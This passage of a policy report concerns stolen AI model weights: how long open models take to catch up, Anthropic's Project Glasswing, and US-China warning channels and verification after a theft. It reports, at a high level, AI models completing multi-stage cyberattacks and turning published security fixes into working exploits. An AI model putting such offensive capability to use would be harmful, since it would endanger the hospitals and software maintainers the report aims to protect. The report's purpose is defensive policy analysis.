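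The simple subtraction can mislead, partly because the lag is measured from the closed model's public release, and a thief may take the model before then. On Raschka's figure, someone who steals a model two months before release has about five months before open models catch up, while someone who steals it two months after release has only about one. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The most valuable models to steal are probably the unreleased ones, for which nobody has measured *g*.

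An average across benchmarks can also hide a large gap in a particular skill. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical, as The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. AISI also found a wider gap on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, but it had fewer long simulations and treats that result as weaker evidence. The gap in hacking is not always larger than the gap in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking.

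If the thief publishes the weights, *g* is effectively zero, because the stolen model is itself the comparable open model. The formula then gives a time of zero, although an urgent warning would still help. A centre's work also keeps some value after *g* runs out, because many potential attackers can't run the largest open models and the danger therefore builds up gradually.

Finally, the subtraction says nothing about how quickly defenders act. Commey's model adds this. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place and λ the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, both per year, and let τ be the length of the window in years. The chance that a given defender is ready before an adversary has the ability and before the window closes is

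μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 (defenders take just under five months on average) and λ = 0.95, a four-month window gives defenders about a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a one-month window gives them 18%. If they take two years on average, even four months gives them only 13%. Nobody has measured these rates for a stolen model. The thief already has the model, so the result applies to everyone else who might get something similar. Still, a centre could gain as much by helping hospitals install updates faster as by finding the thief a month sooner.

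### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which was not a response to a theft. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks on its own. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June, it announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

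The head start lasted roughly five months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived without meaningful safeguards. In a test on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. AISI had warned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Within weeks of that warning, GLM-5.3 had nearly done so, at least on this test.

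Whether defenders used the time well is disputed. Anthropic said that by May the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings by early November, of which only 217, or about 0.6%, were publicly marked as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had by then examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

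The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low for the whole project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. People had also not yet checked many of the 37,966 findings. On 8 October, Anthropic said that its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. But small volunteer projects maintain much of the software that hospitals and banks depend on, and those projects do have a backlog.

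Publishing a security fix can also help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. A centre that distributes fixes after a theft should therefore try to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and getting it onto people's machines, because a published fix may show even attackers without the stolen model what to exploit.

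Z.ai arranged a much shorter head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions. With Commey's illustrative rates, two weeks would be long enough for about 9% of defenders. Z.ai had no obligation to wait, and a short delay is better than none, but most organisations would need more time.

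After a theft, a centre could quickly set up something like Glasswing. The developer would use its original model to look for the software flaws that the thief is most likely to find with the stolen copy, and the centre would pass them to the people who can fix them. The two copies wouldn't find exactly the same flaws, since these models give varying answers and the thief may choose other targets. To save time, the centre should already have a list of maintainers, an agreed order of priority and enough people to check the findings. Glasswing had trouble getting enough people for this even without an emergency.

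### Do a few months matter?

One could argue that this effort is hardly worthwhile. If anyone can download a comparable model within three to seven months, a theft only brings forward what would have happened anyway. The lag estimates and GLM-5.3's result on browser attacks support this view. So does the aftermath of the LLaMA leak, since Meta itself released a better model, Llama 2, for free download in July 2023, less than five months later. A government with few skilled people to spare might then do better to prepare hospitals for the next open model than to chase one stolen copy.

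A few months can still be decisive for the most dangerous abilities. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws in only about six weeks. A thief with the same model in April could have searched for those flaws at the same time, before anyone had fixed them. Delay also has some value even if defenders don't use it. If a stolen model added a 1% chance of catastrophe every month, three months of access would add about 3%, which is a lot for one theft. The 1% is an invented figure, however, and no one has a reliable way to estimate the real one.

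For hacking, the answer depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. If most important flaws stay open for a year, defenders will be nearly as exposed when open models catch up as they were on the day of the theft, and the extra months will have helped little. VulnCheck's count suggests this may be true of much open-source software. It is probably less true of large companies, which can repair their own products and send updates to millions of machines within days. Anthropic could help settle the question by asking Glasswing's partners how many flaws they had fixed by August.

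There is less evidence about biological weapons. AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other abilities, and Raschka's index doesn't measure help with weapons. Defences also take longer to deploy, because a government can't send a vaccine to everyone overnight. A lag of a few months may leave enough time for someone to do great harm but not enough to prepare defences.

The argument from open models also assumes that companies will keep publishing them. Uren expects the current run of powerful open releases to end, and reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models in July. If governments or developers begin to withhold the most dangerous models, a stolen one could remain unmatched for years. Theft would then matter most for those models, and a centre would have much longer to act.

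## How warning channels between rivals fare when one is accused of theft

Only the authorities and companies of the country where a stolen model is running can lawfully isolate the machines it runs on. That country may be a rival of the developer's country, and its government may even have ordered the theft. The United States and China have had crisis lines since 1998, so there is some evidence of how a rival would respond to a warning about a stolen model.

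### Calls that went unanswered

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, traced what happened on these lines, and in similar contacts, when the two countries clashed.

| Year | Event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
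| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | The Chinese military feared an American attack before the US election | The top American general reassured his counterpart over the defence line |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | American defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
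| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refused the defence secretary's call |

Only the contact in 2020 worked as American officials had hoped. That year the Chinese military thought an attack might be coming and wanted reassurance that it was not. In most of the other cases Beijing believed it had been wronged, and answering might have looked like accepting the American account. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

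Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders believe hotlines encourage the US to take more risks near China. A commentary on the website China-US Focus similarly complains that Washington would rather manage a crisis than avoid provoking one. Chinese officials also can't speak to foreigners in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days, so an engineer in Beijing who received the address of a suspicious server might not dare to reply. One remedy, which Freeman and McFarland take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, is a text line that lets a junior official confirm receipt of a message without answering it.

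The procedures can be slow even when both sides are willing. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice, which is enough time for a thief with a one-gigabit connection to send a 1.5-terabyte model to 14 other places, one after another.

Crisis Group is more positive. It says the hotlines and regular defence talks have helped keep relations stable, with no major incident since 2001. But it also says the two governments have implemented them imperfectly and have unequal interests in reducing risk.

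### Channels that stayed busy

The American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres have a better record. Staff at the American centre translate notices in six languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. The San Antonio Observer reports that the two countries exchanged over 25,000 notices under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. That is nearly six a day over 12 years. Most were routine, such as a notice that a bomber had moved to another base.

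New START expired in February 2026, but Russian officials still say they are committed to announcing ballistic missile launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Launch notices are easy to keep up because they reveal little that American satellites wouldn't detect anyway, and an unannounced launch could look like an attack. China has discussed regular launch notices with the United States but gave it little warning of a submarine missile test in July 2026.

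A government can also use a line of this kind to make an accusation. NBC Philadelphia reports that on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used one to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, adding that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace. The two countries kept exchanging arms control notices for years afterwards.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a set of talks on maritime safety, which began under a 1998 agreement. China suspended them in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use these talks as a model for AI and conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides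 get something practical. That seems right for building up contacts, but a 20-month interruption would cover most of the period in which a stolen model is more capable than anything its thief could download.

### When a treaty requires the warning

Legal duties to warn other countries have a mixed record as well. The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until two days after it happened, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to inform, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any state that a dangerous release may affect.

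In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident there and no country sent a notice. The levels abroad were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify other countries.

The World Health Organization's rules give countries 24 hours to report certain outbreaks. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked Beijing for information the next day and got an answer on 3 January. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, as it was supposed to. Dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days, which probably discouraged other governments from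 being as open.

Nuclear incidents and disease outbreaks are hard to conceal because fallout and viruses cross borders, where other countries can detect them. The WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak that others have reported. A copied model leaves nothing for a foreign laboratory to detect, so a government that stays silent about a theft has less reason to fear exposure.

### Why a theft is harder to report than an accident

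If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by mistake, Washington would want to call Beijing to convince it that nobody had ordered an attack. American and Chinese experts warn that a government might have only minutes to judge whether an attack was ordered if an AI system interfered with its nuclear command network, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Beijing would also want the call, because the American side would hold most of the facts.

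When model weights are stolen, the victim sends the warning, and the partner receiving it may be the thief. A guilty partner can use almost everything in the warning. The server addresses show which machines the victim has found, so the thief can move the stolen copy. The date of discovery shows how long the intruders went unnoticed. An innocent partner may take the warning as an accusation and stop answering.

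In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies. In response, China left the two countries' working group on cybersecurity, which closed the forum where officials would have discussed hacking. The governments opened a hotline on cybercrime only in 2016, after their presidents had agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets for commercial gain.

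The accusations of 2026 have done less damage so far. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Washington proposed the AI alert line 12 days after three US agencies accused Chinese firms of carrying out hostile distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Beijing still agreed to the line, but Freeman and McFarland find that it often negotiates new channels after a quarrel and then doesn't use them in the next one. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that it would answer a call about stolen weights.

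The nuclear centres also had an advantage that an AI line won't have. Governments used them to report on their own weapons, about which they knew everything, as Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. Private companies develop the leading AI models, and American oversight of them is light and largely voluntary. The US government could pass on only what the developer had told it and would struggle to answer follow-up questions.

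### The victim's choice in numbers

Suppose the victim's government is deciding whether to send the rival a full report. The numbers here are invented and measure gains and losses in arbitrary points. Preparing the report and risking publicity costs 10. If the partner is innocent, its help is worth 30 on average. If the partner is the thief, it uses the report to hide the copy and improve its methods, which costs the victim 40. If *p* is the probability that the partner is the thief, the expected result is

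30(1 − *p*) − 40*p* − 10 = 20 − 70*p*.

Reporting is worthwhile only if *p* is below (30 − 10)/(30 + 40), or about 29%. A government that puts the chance of guilt at one in three would therefore stay silent, even though the partner is probably innocent and could have helped.

The threshold is (*B* − *C*)/(*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit, *C* is the cost and *L* is the loss. These values are different for other ways of reporting.

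| Type of report | Benefit if innocent | Cost | Loss if guilty | Worth sending if suspicion is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full report sent directly | 30 | 10 | 40 | 29% |
| Full report through a fast neutral intermediary | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40% |
| Full report through a slow neutral intermediary | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| Brief notice | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Full report that may lead to lawsuits | 30 | 25 | 40 | 7% |

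An intermediary can reduce what the victim loses by reporting if it leaves out the victim's name and how investigators traced the copy. If this takes several days, the thief has time to make backups, and the victim would have done better to report directly. Legal protection for companies matters too, because a victim that stands to lose a lot by reporting may tell almost no one.

A brief notice might contain only a server address, a time and a request to isolate the machine. It gives a guilty partner much less useful information than a full report, so it is worth sending at higher levels of suspicion. Its expected result is 15 − 30*p*. On these numbers, a victim should send a full report when *p*, its suspicion of the partner, is below 12.5%, a brief notice when *p* is between 12.5% and 50%, and nothing when *p* is higher. This is consistent with what the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA,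 that the US-China channel would last only if it protected sensitive information well enough.

A full report can harm the victim even if the partner is innocent. If the partner's police seize the server, its government has a copy of the model and may keep it. If that risk cuts the benefit of a full report from 30 to 15, the threshold falls to about 9%. The victim could ask the host to wipe the machine instead, but that would destroy evidence, and nobody abroad could confirm that the police hadn't copied the files first.

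The calculation leaves out the effect on later cases. A partner that learns a year later that it could have helped may share less when it discovers a theft of its own. Telling a guilty government that its operation is no longer secret may also deter the next operation, which was presumably one aim of the 2016 message to Moscow.

### Sending state theft elsewhere

Karson and Koh's design would avoid some of these difficulties, because it covers theft by criminals but refers cases of theft by states elsewhere. Rivals do sometimes cooperate against third parties. Bucknall and colleagues cite American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrencies.

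This limit works once investigators know who the thief is, but on the first night they usually don't. If the rival state is behind 40% of the thefts that lead to servers on its territory, and early evidence can't distinguish these from criminal thefts, the victim sees a 40% chance in every case that the state is responsible. A full report then has an expected result of −8, so the victim says nothing, even in the 60% of cases where the partner would have been willing to help. Excluding state theft from the line doesn't change this, because the victim still can't tell which cases to exclude.

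A brief notice has an expected result of +3 at the same level of suspicion, so it would make sense for the two governments to accept brief technical notices about any stolen model before anyone has identified the thief, and to apply the exclusion only to what follows. The sender could watch whether the servers go offline. A shutdown would not prove much, because a guilty government might switch them off and move the copy, but it would at least interrupt the thief's work.

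If Washington normally sends updates on thefts but closes the line halfway through a case, Beijing can guess that it has become the suspect. It would be safer to keep sending technical notices throughout and make the accusation separately, through ambassadors or national leaders. Some cases will fit neither category, for instance if criminals steal a model on their own initiative and then sell it to an intelligence service.

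The September agreement does not define "incident", and the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term includes a stolen model, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents causing serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If so, the channel might not cover a theft until someone had used the stolen model, no matter who took it.

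### Keeping models from non-state groups

The two governments have discussed the part of the problem on which they most nearly agree, the risk from non-state actors. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent announced a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

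Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. He also wanted to start from American practices and values and then spread them worldwide. That is an awkward basis for an agreement between equals, though he may have been speaking mostly to an American audience.

Neither government appears to have published a protocol since. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the alert mechanism was not yet operating and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. People briefed on the preparations for the Shenzhen summit expected more talks on misuse.

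A protocol would have to deal with the difference between closed and open-weight models, because a promise to guard weights against criminals achieves little if they can download GLM-5.3. In October, Bessent said of the Chinese that "they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. But he had also told the House committee that he wanted more open models, to stop a few large laboratories from dominating the industry, so Washington's position isn't settled.

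The difference also affects how useful each side would find a warning line. American developers keep most of their best models closed and have more to lose from theft. If Beijing restricted its strongest releases, as it was considering in July, Chinese companies would have more secrets to protect and more reason to want warnings.

### Checking a claim without showing the weights

The Chinese government might reply that the suspicious servers hold a Chinese company's own model. The American developer would want to check this, but neither company would show the other its weights.

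The developer can already send Beijing digital signatures of its files, like those that let hosts block exact copies, and investigators there can compare them with the files on the server. The signatures reveal nothing useful about the weights. But this simple check will miss a copy that the thief has trained even slightly, and the developer would have to trust the investigators to report a match.

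To recognise an altered copy, someone has to compare the weights themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss mutually trusted data centres, which all parties are confident will not leak what they process. They also discuss processors with a sealed area that runs only programs both sides have approved. Neither idea was meant for stolen models, but together they suggest a procedure:

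1. Each company gives the other side a digital signature of its model, so that it can't substitute a different one later.
2. Both deliver their weights in encrypted form to machines that engineers from the two countries have inspected.
3. The sealed part of the processor decrypts the weights and runs a comparison program that both sides have read.
4. The program releases one result, such as a score for how similar the two sets of weights are.
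5. Inspectors put the same questions to the model in the data centre and the one on the suspicious servers. If the answers clearly differ, the Chinese company may have delivered the wrong model.

The choice of machines would also cause disputes, because whoever supplies them could hide a back door. A similar problem arises under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

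Rivals are not close to using any of this. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development, and that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". One tamper-resistant device that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. Physical inspections can replace some of the missing technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Two years after they wrote this, no data centre of this kind appears to exist between the United States and China.

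Research on it might still be a good subject for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on ways to check limits on nuclear tests.

Even a perfect comparison would only settle whether one particular model was the stolen one. It couldn't rule out a copy elsewhere in the country. The developer also takes a greater risk if its partner is innocent, because its most valuable secret would then be in a building it shares with a rival that doesn't already have it. A thief would learn little from a second copy of the weights.

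### With the rival or without it

A reasonable argument for leaving China out of any arrangement that deals with theft is that members could exchange full reports without worrying that the suspect was reading them. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking about AI cooperation in general, but the argument applies more strongly to a detailed account of how intruders got into an American laboratory.

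A group without China already exists, at least on paper. In November 2026, the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Several of the partners host large data centres, so a thief who rented servers in one of these countries might be fairly easy to reach. VOA's report doesn't mention an emergency desk or a common procedure for warnings. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

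A group of allied countries cannot isolate a server in China. If criminals are running the stolen model there, only the Chinese authorities can stop them. They may want to, since the same model could be used against Chinese hospitals and banks. Leaving China out would also give thieves a reason to run their copy there. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two governments need to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities to set up an alert line, but don't need to trust each other first. This is plausible if they are sharing a server's address, but much less so if they are sharing a report on a break-in.

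The developer's government could use the two arrangements differently, giving its allies the full report and Beijing only the brief notice. It would need to keep the two apart, because the brief notice would lose its benefit if an ally passed on the full report. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, so a modest exchange of this sort may be all that is possible.

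The line would be more likely to work in an emergency if officials used it on ordinary days. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed that the two countries notify each other of major training runs and new military AI systems, as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to announce certain missile launches. American developers would probably resist disclosing their training runs to a competitor. A daily test message would reveal nothing, and it would let the United States check whether Beijing's end was staffed before it had a theft to report.
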